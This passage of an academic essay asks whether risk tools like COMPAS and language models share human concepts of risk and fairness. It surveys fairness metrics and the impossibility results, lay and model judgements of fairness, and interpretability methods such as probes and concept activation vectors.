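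Suppose "high risk" is thick. An outsider hears judges use it for men likely to commit assault or robbery but not for men likely to shoplift. The next defendant is almost certain to keep sending threatening messages to his former wife. The outsider has noticed that the high-risk men all used physical force, so he expects the judges not to call this defendant high risk. But they do, because they understand how the messages affect her.

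R. M. Hare rejected the second premise. He thought an outsider could notice similarities between old cases and new ones, such as the victims' fear, and work out from these where the word applies. He also thought a purely descriptive concept could cover exactly the cases insiders call chaste, and that people can express it by putting "chaste" in scare quotes. McDowell's supporters answer that only an evaluative similarity unites the cases, a claim known as the shapelessness hypothesis. They sometimes support it by saying it explains why outsiders fail, but this won't persuade Hare, who denies that they fail.

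Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka reject the first premise instead. On their analysis, calling a distribution just means that it is good and that certain properties make it good, without specifying which. An outsider who can't judge what makes distributions good can't fill in the missing properties. Thick concepts can then be combinations of description and ordinary goodness even though outsiders can't extend them to new cases. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, also finds that the argument assumes too much about what McDowell's opponents must accept. But Elstein and Hurka agree that a learner that can't evaluate would fail, so it is Hare's reply, not theirs, that supports the case for such a machine.

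A model trained on people's verdicts is much like Hare's outsider, with thousands of cases to learn from. In Balagopalan and colleagues' experiment, models trained on people's judgements of rule violations predicted such judgements better than models trained on plain facts. This gives Hare some support, since presumably none of the models cared about dress codes. But McDowell's premise is about whether a learner can apply the concept to unfamiliar kinds of case, such as threatening messages after a series of assaults, and the study was not designed to test that.

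A language model isn't quite an outsider, because it has learned from people who wrote about why they valued things. This might give it the imaginative grasp that Williams required, or it might only let it predict what someone with that grasp would say. COMPAS can't settle the dispute, because its designers trained it on later offences rather than on judges' use of "high risk". It could therefore fail to follow the judges' usage even if the phrase were purely descriptive.

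### Sharing a concept with an opponent

Sally Haslanger's *How Not to Change the Subject* (2019) combines externalism about content with an account of what social associations are for. She takes a concept's content to be a division of the possible things in the world, such as into dogs and everything else. People with different conceptions of dogs can still share the concept, as Haslanger does with a neighbour who mainly sorts dogs into "yippy" and "scary".

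Haslanger separates having a concept from being "conversant" with it in a particular setting, which means responding as people there expect. The content of the concept pink is just the colour, but in some settings someone who doesn't connect pink with femininity isn't conversant with it. A statistician could likewise share the concept of high risk with a judge but not be conversant with it in court, where people might expect the phrase to prompt concern for victims. A language model could be good at producing such responses because people write about them. COMPAS doesn't produce them at all. It probably lacks the concept as well on Haslanger's account, because having a concept requires a set of capacities for handling information and coordinating with others.

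The dispute over same-sex marriage involved people with opposed beliefs about who could marry. Haslanger describes three ways of understanding it:

- Legal, religious and social marriage had different content all along, although people assumed that they matched.
- They have the same content, and some religious traditions or legal systems misunderstand what marriage is.
- They once had the same content, but it changed in some of these systems and not in others.

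She uses the last possibility to argue that a concept can stay the same when what it refers to changes. People have set the length of the metre at least six times since 1798, and they plausibly kept the same concept throughout. The concept of marriage can likewise stay the same if marriage keeps its role in social life of helping people manage intimacy and bring up children.

If Haslanger is right, people can sometimes share a concept without agreeing on what it refers to. A reformer who wants "high risk" to cover only violence and an official who uses it for any new arrest may be arguing about the same concept, because both use it to decide whom to detain. Cappelen objects that concepts have no such function. People can use "freedom" to promote freedom, undermine it or make fun of it, and these uses have in common only that they are about freedom. Haslanger replies that a thing's function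 depends on which system one wants to explain, just as bees are pollinators in growing corn and producers in making honey. Her account allows the reformer and the official to share a concept, but it gives no reason to think that COMPAS shares it too, since officials decide what role its scores play in court.

### When understanding is too thin or too different

Externalists don't claim that using a word is always enough for having the concept. The people in Burge's examples are competent speakers who know a good deal about arthritis or sofas. If a man thought "arthritis" was the name of a Greek island, nobody would say that he used the word to express beliefs about inflammation of the joints, even if he would happily accept a correction. Butlin notes that some philosophers, including Jessica Brown and Sanford Goldberg, think people can fail to share a concept if one of them understands too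 little or their conceptions differ too much.

COMPAS has no understanding of risk, so it falls outside these limits wherever one draws them. A language model is harder to place. Butlin's chatbot would have excellent textbook knowledge of headaches but no experience of even related sensations, whereas people with an incomplete understanding of headaches usually know what one feels like and little about the medicine. In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of the language-processing researchers surveyed agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

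Sawyer's account suggests giving more weight to how a thinker sorts cases than to how well the thinker explains them. Someone who calls overstuffed armchairs "sofas" grasps the concept only partially, while the man with the false theory can tell sofas from other things and so grasps it fully. By this standard, a language model that defined "high risk" perfectly but applied it to the wrong defendants would have a weaker grasp than a judge who applied it correctly but couldn't define it. However, Sawyer was writing about people who already spoke the language, so whether sorting cases correctly would be enough for a machine remains an open question.

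## What people and formal definitions mean by "fairness"

COMPAS produces a number that people call a risk score, so one can ask what that number refers to. It has no output for fairness, which is usually a condition that people impose on the scores or check afterwards. An auditor compares the scores of two groups, such as Black and white defendants, and calls the tool fair if the scores meet the condition. A designer can build the condition into training by penalising any gap between the groups.

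A tabular risk model can meet such a condition without having a concept of fairness, just as a bridge can meet a building code without having a concept of safety. Penalising gaps during training doesn't change this, because the penalty is part of the training program. Butlin's account requires some part of the model to have the function of carrying information about fairness, and no part of the finished model has that function.

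The model can still treat people unfairly. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) doubts that algorithms have motivating reasons, so he looks at causes instead. On his account, an algorithm is unfair to a man because of his race only if his race causes or explains the way it treats him. For COMPAS, then, we should compare a judge's concept of fairness with the fairness condition that the system's designers or critics chose. A language model that answers "Is this fair?" is different because it gives a verdict itself.

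### The formal conditions

Hedden lists eleven statistical conditions that researchers have proposed for fair predictions. The argument about COMPAS mostly concerns these, where "reoffend" stands for whatever outcome the records contain, such as a new arrest:

- **Calibration within groups.** Among people with a given score, the share who reoffend is the same in every group and equals the score.
- **Equal false positive rates.** Among people who don't reoffend, the tool wrongly labels the same share of each group high risk.
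- **Equal false negative rates.** Among people who do reoffend, the tool wrongly labels the same share of each group low risk.

COMPAS ranks aren't probabilities, but they can meet the weaker kind of calibration that Chouldechova (2017) uses in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. This calibration requires only that people with the same rank reoffend equally often in each group. She also defines predictive parity, which requires that the same share of each group's "high risk" people reoffend.

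Calibration and predictive parity appeal to people who use the score, such as a judge who wants a score of 8 to be equally good evidence of risk for every defendant. Equal error rates appeal to the people being assessed, since two defendants who would not reoffend can reasonably expect the same chance of being wrongly labeled high risk.

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires the tool to label the same share of each group high risk, regardless of outcomes. Chouldechova finds this requirement hard to justify for predicting crime. Hedden points out that even an algorithm that predicted everybody's behaviour perfectly would violate it if one group reoffended more often than another.

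### Why a tool can rarely meet all the conditions

Chouldechova connects these conditions with an equation. Let *p* be the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of "high risk" labels that turn out right. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. For a group of *n* people:

1. The number who reoffend is np, and the tool correctly labels np × (1 − FNR) of them high risk.
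2. For every correct "high risk" label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the number of wrong labels is np × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. The number who don't reoffend is n(1 − p). Dividing the wrong labels by this number gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a model has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but the groups' base rates are 50 and 30 per cent.

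| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly labelled high risk | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly labelled high risk | 233 | 140 |
| People who don't reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 20% |

People who would not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be wrongly labelled "high risk" if they belong to the group with the higher base rate. A designer could lower that group's false positive rate to 20 per cent, but only by changing its PPV or its false negative rate. If the PPV stayed at 0.6, the tool would miss 70 per cent of the group's reoffenders instead of 30 per cent. If the false negative rate stayed at 30 per cent, the PPV would rise to 0.78, and a "high risk" label would be stronger evidence of reoffending in this group than in the other.

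The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores that represent probabilities. Hedden notes that these results apply to human predictions too.

### The dispute over COMPAS

In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among defendants who did reoffend, it rated Black defendants low risk about half as often as white defendants.

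Northpointe replied that the tool was not biased, because a high rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Flores and colleagues also rejected ProPublica's charge, because Black and white defendants with the same rank reoffended about equally often.

Both sides were right about the figures. Chouldechova examined 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants from ProPublica's Broward County data. COMPAS was roughly calibrated in her weaker sense. It also had predictive parity if "high risk" meant any rank above 4, but its error rates were unequal. ProPublica used this cut-off, which counts Northpointe's "medium" group as high risk. Some critics preferred to count only ranks above 7, but the error rates still differed considerably.

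Part of the gap follows from the base rates, which were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. With these base rates, a tool with equal PPVs and equal false negative rates for both groups would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual false negative rate was lower for Black defendants, which widens the gap.

ProPublica and Northpointe argued about the word "biased", but in effect each used "fair" for a different condition. They still seem to have shared a concept of fairness and had different beliefs about what it requires. If they had agreed to call the two conditions "equal error rates" and "equal reliability", they would still have disagreed about which one a court should demand. By contrast, an American and an English person who both say "football" could end their confusion by using different words for the two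 games.

### Fairness as an essentially contested concept

W. B. Gallie called concepts that invite this sort of dispute "essentially contested". People who fully understand such a concept still disagree about how to apply it, and no new fact or definition ends the argument.

Skirpan and Gorelick (2017), in *The Authority of "Fair" in Machine Learning*, argue that communities work out what is fair for particular situations, and that disagreement is a normal part of this. On their view, a machine learning system can be fair only if its makers justify their definition of fairness for the situation and give the people affected a way to object. They also distinguish whether a system's results are fair from whether it is fair to build the system at all. For example, Facebook users were angry that it classified teenagers by whether they felt "insecure" or "worthless", and equal error rates for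 boys and girls would not have addressed their complaint.

In *Fairness as Equal Concession*, the philosophers van Nood and Yeomans (2021) treat the formal conditions as measures of how well a system follows one old principle, "treat like cases alike". The principle doesn't specify which cases are alike. Aristotle thought fairness meant sharing out honours according to merit, but restoring both parties to equality after an injury, whatever their merits. In the COMPAS dispute, ProPublica compared people who had behaved alike, while Flores and colleagues compared people with the same score, so each side could claim to follow the principle. Van Nood and Yeomans prefer Christopher McMahon's idea that an arrangement is fair when, in each person's view, everyone has given up about the same amount. Judgements of fairness therefore stay open to revision as circumstances and perspectives change.

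Even people who agree on a fairness condition may disagree about how large a gap violates it. In American employment, a group's selection rate counts as unfair if it is below 80 per cent of the most successful group's rate. Wilson and colleagues say that this threshold comes from legal precedent and that there is no evidence it marks unfairness better than 70 or 90 per cent would.

But persistent disagreement about fairness doesn't prove that every answer is equally good. Few people would accept "our community sees it differently" as a defence of a tool that added two points to every Black defendant's score. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) takes the middle position that no mathematical definition captures all of fairness, but each captures something desirable.

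The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, thinks people debating whether algorithms are fair are focusing on the wrong thing. Even if ProPublica had found no difference between Black and white defendants, one could still ask whether a state may lock people up for crimes they have not committed. He thinks comparing error rates is worthwhile, but only to look for warning signs about the whole system of decisions, including the chance to appeal. If a court wrongs all defendants equally, some would call that a matter of justice and keep "fairness" for comparisons between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* covers both kinds of complaint and treats the choice of word as unimportant.

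### Hedden's case against most of the conditions

Hedden denies that most of the formal conditions are requirements of fairness. His argument runs as follows:

1. If a condition is necessary for fairness, every fair algorithm meets it.
2. A plainly fair algorithm, which makes the best predictions possible, can break every condition on the list except calibration within groups, even when the base rates are equal.
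3. So none of those other conditions is necessary for fairness.

He supports the second premise with an example about coin flips, which I give here with invented numbers. Two rooms each hold 100 people, and everyone has a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses the labelled chance as its score and predicts heads whenever that chance is above 50 per cent. Its input doesn't include which room each person is in.

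| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 60 with an 80% chance, 40 with a 5% chance | 50 with a 60% chance, 50 with a 40% chance |
| Expected heads | 50 | 50 |
| Predicted heads | 60 | 50 |
| False positive rate | 24% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 4% | 40% |
| "Heads" predictions that are right | 80% | 60% |

Calibration holds here, because a coin with a 60 per cent score lands heads 60 per cent of the time, but the other ten conditions all fail. Yet the algorithm does not seem unfair to anyone in Room B. It makes more mistakes there because those coins are harder to predict. Hedden accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, but denies that they are unfair in themselves.

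The example counts against the view that equal error rates are part of what "fair" means. It is harder to apply to COMPAS, because a court doesn't know a person's chance of reoffending and has to estimate it from records that police helped to create. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a reply to Hedden by Hertweck and three colleagues, who argue that morally different types of prediction need different fairness conditions. In the Northside and Southside example, calibrated scores were twice as high in one district for the same behaviour, which shows that calibration is not enough for fairness. This is consistent with Hedden's view, which is only that calibration may be necessary.

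Hedden is also mainly concerned with predictions, and he says that people can use a fair prediction unfairly. For decisions, Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose a principle that could make error rates relevant to fairness again. They consider a decision rule unfair if people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes have different prospects of benefit or harm. If staying out of trouble is what justifies a defendant's freedom, and a court jails everyone with a high score, unequal false positive rates make the court's rule unfair even if the scores are fair.

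### What lay people understand and endorse

Experts wrote the formal conditions, and other people may not understand them. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) recruited people online, presented the conditions to them as rules for a manager to follow, such as rules for hiring, and tested their understanding with nine questions. The first survey, of 147 people, covered demographic parity, and the average score was 6.2. Of the 146 who said how they had answered, 57 reported using their own ideas of fairness instead of the rule or mixed with it.

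In a second survey, 349 people each read one of four hiring rules and answered questions about it. The average score was 53 per cent after the researchers removed questions that measured understanding poorly. Seven of the original nine questions had only two possible answers, so this is not far above what guessing would give. The false negative rule, which requires the manager to turn down the same share of qualified men as of qualified women, was the hardest, with scores about 11 percentage points lower than for demographic parity. People who understood their rule better liked it slightly less (correlation −0.11).

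Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, studied which fairness conditions people endorse without first explaining the conditions to them. They recruited 100 online workers for a scenario about predicting crime and 100 for one about skin cancer. Each participant compared up to 20 pairs of imaginary algorithms. For each pair, the participant saw both algorithms' predictions for ten people and what happened to those people, then chose the more discriminatory algorithm. Both algorithms in a pair were equally accurate. A program picked each new pair to find out which of four fairness conditions best fitted the participant's choices.

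The researchers had expected most participants to care about error rates in the crime scenario and equal accuracy in the cancer scenario. Instead, demographic parity fitted the choices of 80 per cent of participants for crime and 73 per cent for cancer. Equal false negative rates fitted the choices of 4 per cent for crime and none for cancer. Chouldechova finds demographic parity hard to justify for predicting crime.

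They may have done so because demographic parity is the easiest condition to check. One typical explanation, "It expected only black females to reoffend", refers to the predictions but not to what the people went on to do. When the researchers showed new participants the calculated gaps under all four conditions, demographic parity still fitted the answers of 17 of 20 for crime, but only 9 of 20 for cancer. Participants were asked about discrimination, which they may not equate with unfairness. One of them raised the same difficulty as Hedden, asking, "is it discriminatory to predict correctly?"

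Later studies with more options found less agreement. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), 18 people without AI expertise chose among fairness conditions for a credit-rating system. Seven preferred conditional statistical parity, which compares groups only among applicants who are similar in factors such as savings and employment. The well-known conditions "equal opportunity" and "equalized odds", which compare error rates between groups, got one vote each. Participants in *I think this is fair* (2025) chose different conditions for different personal features, and some wanted to combine parts of several conditions into a new one.

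*A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-aware Mathematical Notions of Outcome Fairness* (Yaghini, Krause and Heidari, 2021) suggests a reason for the poor fit. Equal error rates make sense as a definition of fairness if what a defendant deserves depends only on whether he would reoffend. Participants in the study, who were asked about pairs of hypothetical defendants, also considered age and criminal history, among other things. A judge who thinks a 19-year-old deserves more leniency than a 40-year-old with the same prospects is using a wider idea of fairness than any condition on error rates can express.

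*Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that studies of this kind implicitly assume that people are good judges of what is fair. The objection is sound if the aim is to choose a condition for a court, because most people could be wrong, but it matters less for finding out what people mean by "fairness". *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms* (2022) points out that people might not see a system with equal error rates as fair, and suggests that "fairness" may then be the wrong name for measures of error.

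### Language models that judge cases

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compares language models' judgments of fairness with people's. Seven models were given the same questions that 150 people had answered in an earlier study. In one question, four pirates divide ten pieces of treasure. The model plays a pirate who receives a trophy worth $43 to him and a jacket worth $30, and it must say whether this share is acceptable.

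This pirate values the whole treasure at $236, so an equal quarter would be worth $59 to him. His share is proportional because he values it at $73, which is more than that. The division may still not be envy-free, which means that nobody prefers somebody else's share to their own. If another pirate got the stone bust, the diamond and the radio, the first pirate would value that share at $101.

The models gave the same answer as the matching person in 55 to 67 per cent of cases. The newest model, GPT-5.6-Terra, matched in 61 per cent, less often than the much smaller Phi-4-14B. Models and people agreed most about very large and very small shares, where people also agreed most with each other. Models and people ranked the fairness standards in the same order, with envy-free divisions at the top. But people accepted about half of the shares that met only a weaker standard, and most models accepted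 far fewer.

Han and colleagues used another language model to classify the written reasoning of three of the models, and found that it changed with the question. When the models were shown only their own share, their reasoning was mostly about whether that share was at least a quarter of the total. When asked whether they would swap with another pirate, they mostly reasoned about what they would gain, unless the division was envy-free.

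This is weak evidence that the models lack the concept of fairness, because people's answers also depended on the question. People found 73 per cent of shares acceptable when asked directly but turned down a swap in only 31 per cent of cases. The study counts a wish to swap as a judgement that the share is unfair, but a person can think a share fair and still want a better one. The models were stricter than people, but that doesn't show that they have a different concept either, since a strict judge and a lenient one can share a concept of fairness. Models also accepted fewer shares when the question said "fair" instead of "acceptable", as people had in earlier research, which is some evidence that models and people use the word in the same way.

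On Butlin's account, what developers trained the models for would also matter, and these experiments don't test that. They do show a difference in how people and models disagree. Human answers varied from person to person, especially in hard cases. When the researchers trained Phi-4-14B further on the human answers, it matched people better on questions about acceptable shares, but mainly because it gave the most common human answer more often. If fairness is essentially contested, a model that always gives the majority answer doesn't capture part of how people use the concept.

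Other studies test how models act instead of how they judge a share. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) found that the models it tested did not divide resources in the way people prefer. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on judicial decisions and found widespread inconsistency and bias. Neither result settles whether the models have a concept of fairness, because a human judge may know what "fair" means and still sentence one group more harshly than another.

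## How shared meaning is tested

The simplest way to test whether a model shares a human concept is to compare its answers with people's, as Han and colleagues did for fairness. This requires no access to the model's workings, so outsiders can test even commercial tools. Researchers with access can also look for the concept inside the model, or change the model's internal state and see how this affects the output. Agreement in answers is mainly evidence about reference. Internal tests can also provide evidence about the model's conception and the inferences it makes.

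### Agreement on ordinary and unusual cases

A person and a model that sort cases in the same way may be picking out the same property, but their agreement is weak evidence of this if the cases vary too little. Suppose everyone in a court's records has either never been arrested before or been arrested at least three times, most recently within the past two years. One classifier labels defendants high risk if they have three or more earlier arrests, and another does so if their last arrest was within the past two years. Both agree with the judge on every case in the records, but they would disagree with each other about a defendant whose three arrests are all more than two years old, or one with a single recent arrest.

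| Defendant | Earlier arrests | Last arrest | Classifier that counts arrests | Classifier that checks the past two years | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat offender | 5 | 1 year ago | High | High | High |
| First offender | 0 | Never | Low | Low | Low |
| Man of 70 | 4 | 46 years ago | High | Low | Low |
| Student of 19 | 1 | Last month | Low | High | Low |

The student's case shows that the second classifier follows a different rule from the judge's, although the case of the man of 70 suggests that they share a concept. If 99 of every 100 test cases were ordinary, both classifiers would still agree with the judge at least 99 per cent of the time.

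Nobody can test every case. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) point out that agreement on a sample doesn't guarantee agreement on cases outside it. With only 20 yes-or-no facts about each defendant, there are 2²⁰ possible records, or about a million. A black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Testers therefore have to guess on which unusual cases the model's output is likely to differ from people's judgments.

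Real models fail in this way. Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022), in *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, found that classifiers for abusive language spot open abuse fairly reliably, even in material unlike their training data, but miss new kinds of subtle abuse, such as anti-Asian hate speech connected with COVID. A test made up of open insults would not have revealed the problem. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) mention image models that recognise elephants more by hide texture than by shape, and others that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A photograph of a fish in a river would be an unusual case for such a model.

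However, disagreement about an unusual case doesn't prove that two concepts are different. Rane and colleagues describe young children who see the same quantity of liquid poured into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and think the tall glass contains more. A child and an adult could agree about every pair of identical glasses and still disagree here. Rane and colleagues conclude that the child lacks the concept of volume. One could also say that the child is thinking about volume but has a false belief about it, as Burge's patient did about arthritis. More cases of the same kind would not settle this, because both descriptions predict the same answers.

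### How far people agree with one another

A test of shared meaning should not require more agreement between a model and a person than people reach among themselves. In *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, Durstewitz and Buehler (2026) review earlier experiments in which people often disagreed about what falls under a concept and what defines it. Even experts disagreed about definitions in their own field. Durstewitz and Buehler also cite Marti and colleagues (2023), who found that people are largely unaware of these differences and strongly tend to assume that others understand a concept as they do. A judge who reads "high risk" on a score sheet makes the same assumption.

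Durstewitz and Buehler asked 125 people to define nine everyday concepts: plant, flower, rose, clothing, jacket, blazer, game, board game and chess. Each definition had to be 100 to 150 characters long. A language model trained to compare sentences turned each definition into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings got similar vectors. The researchers then compared every pair of people's definitions using the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. They rescaled the average to get a measure they call sharedness:

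sharedness = (1 + average cosine) ÷ 2

The similarity score for people's definitions of the same thing ranged from 0.787 for "plant" to 0.847 for "jacket". These scores measure how alike the definitions were, not the percentage of people who share the concept. The average cosine between a definition of a rose and a definition of a jacket was 0.330, which would be 0.665 on the same scale. People's definitions of a plant were more alike than definitions of two unrelated things, but by less than 0.787 suggests.

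Participants also chose which of two descriptions was closer to their own understanding of a concept. For "plant", one pair was a tall oak in a wild forest and a small orchid in a pot. The researchers predicted that people would choose the description whose vector was closer to that of their own definition. These predictions were right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Predictions based on another participant's definition were almost as accurate, at 60.6 per cent. When participants answered the same question twice, they gave the same answer 89 per cent of the time.

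Participants' definitions of a jacket were the most alike, but they split 58 to 60 on one question about jackets. They presumably agreed on what counts as a jacket and pictured different typical ones. The study therefore measures conceptions and gives little reason to think people refer to different things. Likewise, a model could have an unusual picture of a typical high-risk offender and still apply the term to the same people as a judge.

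The study is a limited standard for concepts such as risk and fairness because none of its nine concepts is moral and four in five participants were not native English speakers. The method also assumes that a text-trained model can measure how close two people's definitions are in meaning. Two other models gave similar results, but they were also trained on text and might make the same mistakes.

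### Reading a concept from inside a model

A neural network turns each input into activations, which are lists of numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. A probe is a small classifier that tries to read a concept from these numbers. Building one takes four steps:

1. People collect examples that contain the concept, such as comments with threats in them, and examples that don't.
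2. The researcher runs the network on each example and records its activations at one layer.
3. A program trains the probe to tell the two sets of activations apart.
4. The researcher tests the probe on new examples.

If the probe works, the activations contain information about threats, but this doesn't show that the network uses it. Suppose a network that scores comments for toxicity has only two activations, *a* and *b*, and *a* is larger than *b* in every comment with a threat and smaller in all others. A probe that checks whether *a* is larger than *b* will find every threat, whatever the network does with the two numbers afterwards.

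A concept activation vector helps to test whether the network uses them. It is an arrow at right angles to the boundary between the two groups, pointing towards the examples that contain the concept. In this example the boundary is the line where *a* equals *b*, and the arrow is (1, −1). To take a small step along it, the researcher adds 0.1 to *a* and subtracts 0.1 from *b*. The effect depends on how the network calculates its toxicity score:

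Score = 2a + b: the change is 2 × 0.1 − 0.1 = +0.1

Score = a + b: the change is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0

The probe is perfect in both cases, but only the first network uses the difference between threats and other comments. In 2018, Been Kim and colleagues turned this idea into a method called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). TCAV takes a small step of this kind from many inputs, and the usual score is the share of inputs for which the output rises. *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships Learned by Abusive Language Classifiers* (2023) uses random texts as the examples without the concept and computes many vectors. This gives a spread of scores, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of examples.

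The choice of examples matters because a probe learns whatever separates the two sets. If all the threatening comments are short and all the others are long, the probe may detect length. Sharkey and colleagues say that probes need carefully chosen data and that they detect correlations instead of the variables that cause the output, and list both as open problems.

Researchers can also be too quick to name what they find. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single activation that correlated reasonably well with whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, think the label isn't bad at first glance, but they expect what the neuron tracks to differ systematically from human sentiment, in ways nobody has yet worked out. A correlation on ordinary texts can't rule this out, just as agreement on ordinary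 defendants couldn't distinguish the two classifiers in the court example.

Probes can therefore show whether a model has the information a concept would require, but not whether any part of the model has the function of carrying that information, which Butlin's account requires. COMPAS has little to probe because it adds up weighted items, with no intermediate step that could represent danger or blame.

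### Changing the representation

A stronger test changes the network's internal state and checks whether the output changes as the concept predicts. The philosopher Timo Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, argues that part of a model represents a concept only if it meets two conditions:

- It becomes active when the input is an instance of the concept.
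- Removing or altering it takes away or changes what the concept does in the model's predictions.

For example, if part of a network represents addition, it should be active whenever the network adds, and removing it should make the network fail at sums it could do before.

Parts of networks often respond to a concept but have little effect on the network's performance. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, give the example of a neuron in a bird classifier that is active when a picture shows wings. Removing such a neuron changes the classifier's performance little or not at all. They also doubt that networks would develop human concepts by accident. One reason people share concepts is that they need to communicate, and these networks were trained without that need.

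But the network may store information about wings across many neurons, so that losing one has little effect. Freiesleben and König note that common training techniques penalise a network for relying too heavily on single neurons. So if removing a neuron has little effect, that counts against the claim that this neuron represents wings, but not against the claim that the network does. Freiesleben thinks that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones, and that the evidence that single neurons represent them is weak.

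Interventions are also the best way to test whether a model draws the same inferences from a concept as people do. Suppose researchers find a direction in a language model's activations that seems to represent a victim's injury. If they push the activations further in that direction while the model summarises a case, the model should describe the offence as more serious and recommend more support for the victim, but it should not change the defendant's age or the date of the trial. If the age changes, the direction represents something besides injury. If the model describes a worse injury but treats the offence as no more serious, it isn't making an inference that most people would make.

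A model could still pass in one task and fail in another. Freiesleben discusses Florian Boge's view that networks learn "functional concept proxies", which support the same inferences as a concept in some contexts without capturing its meaning or its relations to other concepts. To tell such a proxy from a concept, researchers would have to repeat the intervention in several tasks, such as summarising a case, answering questions about it and translating it.

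*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) similarly distinguishes two ways an explanation can fit a model. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. For example, "it labels people high risk if they have three earlier arrests" fits the outputs of both classifiers in the court records, but matches the steps of only one.

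Interventions can also mislead. Freiesleben and König warn that models handle inputs poorly when they are very unlike the training data. Altering a model's activations may put it in a state that no real input would produce, and its output then reveals little about how it normally works. Small steps along an activation vector reduce this problem, but they test only the effects of small changes.

### The "respectful" study

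Google researchers Hutchinson, Pittl and Mitchell (2019) used activation vectors in *Interpreting Social Respect* to study how neural networks encode concepts such as "respectful" and "abusive", and how these relate to social identities such as "gay" and "straight". They tested two versions of Perspective, a tool that scores online comments from 0 to 1 for how likely they are to be toxic. Its developers had taken steps to reduce bias in the later version.

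Online comments often use words such as "gay" and "transgender" as abuse, so the researchers needed examples of respectful language from elsewhere. They set up a website called Project Respect, where people could enter up to three words for their own identity and write positive statements using them. To find contributors, they went to events such as the Sydney Mardi Gras and San Francisco Pride. They then built vectors from four sets of examples:

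- Toxic comments from the internet about LGBTIQ+ identities.
- Comments from the internet about the same identities that human raters had judged not to be toxic.
- Words that contributors to Project Respect used for their own identities.
- Positive statements from Project Respect.

In the earlier version, the toxic and non-toxic comments both had high TCAV scores, so moving a comment's internal representation towards harmless comments about LGBTIQ+ people tended to raise its toxicity score. The Project Respect examples also had moderately high scores. In the later version, the scores for toxic and non-toxic comments differed greatly, and the Project Respect examples scored much lower than before.

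The earlier version had therefore learned to associate certain identities with toxicity, even in harmless comments. This is closer to a person's social associations than anything in COMPAS, because the association was part of how the model processed language and affected its output. The change between versions also shows that developers can weaken such an association.

The results are weaker evidence about whether either version had the concept of respect. All the respectful examples were about particular identities, so the vectors may partly reflect the identity words or a cheerful tone. A better test would include respectful comments with no identity words and cheerful but insulting ones. It would also check whether the model distinguishes respect from politeness, as people do.

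### Learned associations in word vectors

Another way to look for social associations is to measure which words a text-trained model places close together. Rane and colleagues mention the best-known kind of pattern, in which "man" stands to "king" roughly as "woman" stands to "queen". A researcher could test "high risk" for a racial association by comparing its vector with those of first names:

association = average cosine with names common among Black Americans − average cosine with names common among white Americans

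If the averages were 0.35 and 0.25, for example, the association would be 0.10. A result near zero would mean that the phrase was about equally close to both groups of names. The same method could show whether a model places "high risk" nearer to "dangerous" or to "disease".

A single figure of this kind suits older models better than newer ones. Older models gave each word one fixed vector, while newer language models compute a new vector for each context. The vector for "high risk" may therefore be near "disease" in a sentence about smoking and near "violent" in a presentence report, so researchers would have to test the phrase in many sentences.

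These tests examine a model's conception of a phrase. They can show that the model has picked up an association from text, but not what the phrase refers to or whether the association affects its verdicts. Rane and colleagues caution that human-like patterns in a model's representations don't guarantee that it uses them in a human-like way. To check whether an association affects verdicts, researchers could change only the defendant's name in a case file and see whether the model still labels him high risk. They could also weaken the association inside the model and compare its verdicts before and after.

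### Concept bottleneck models and leakage

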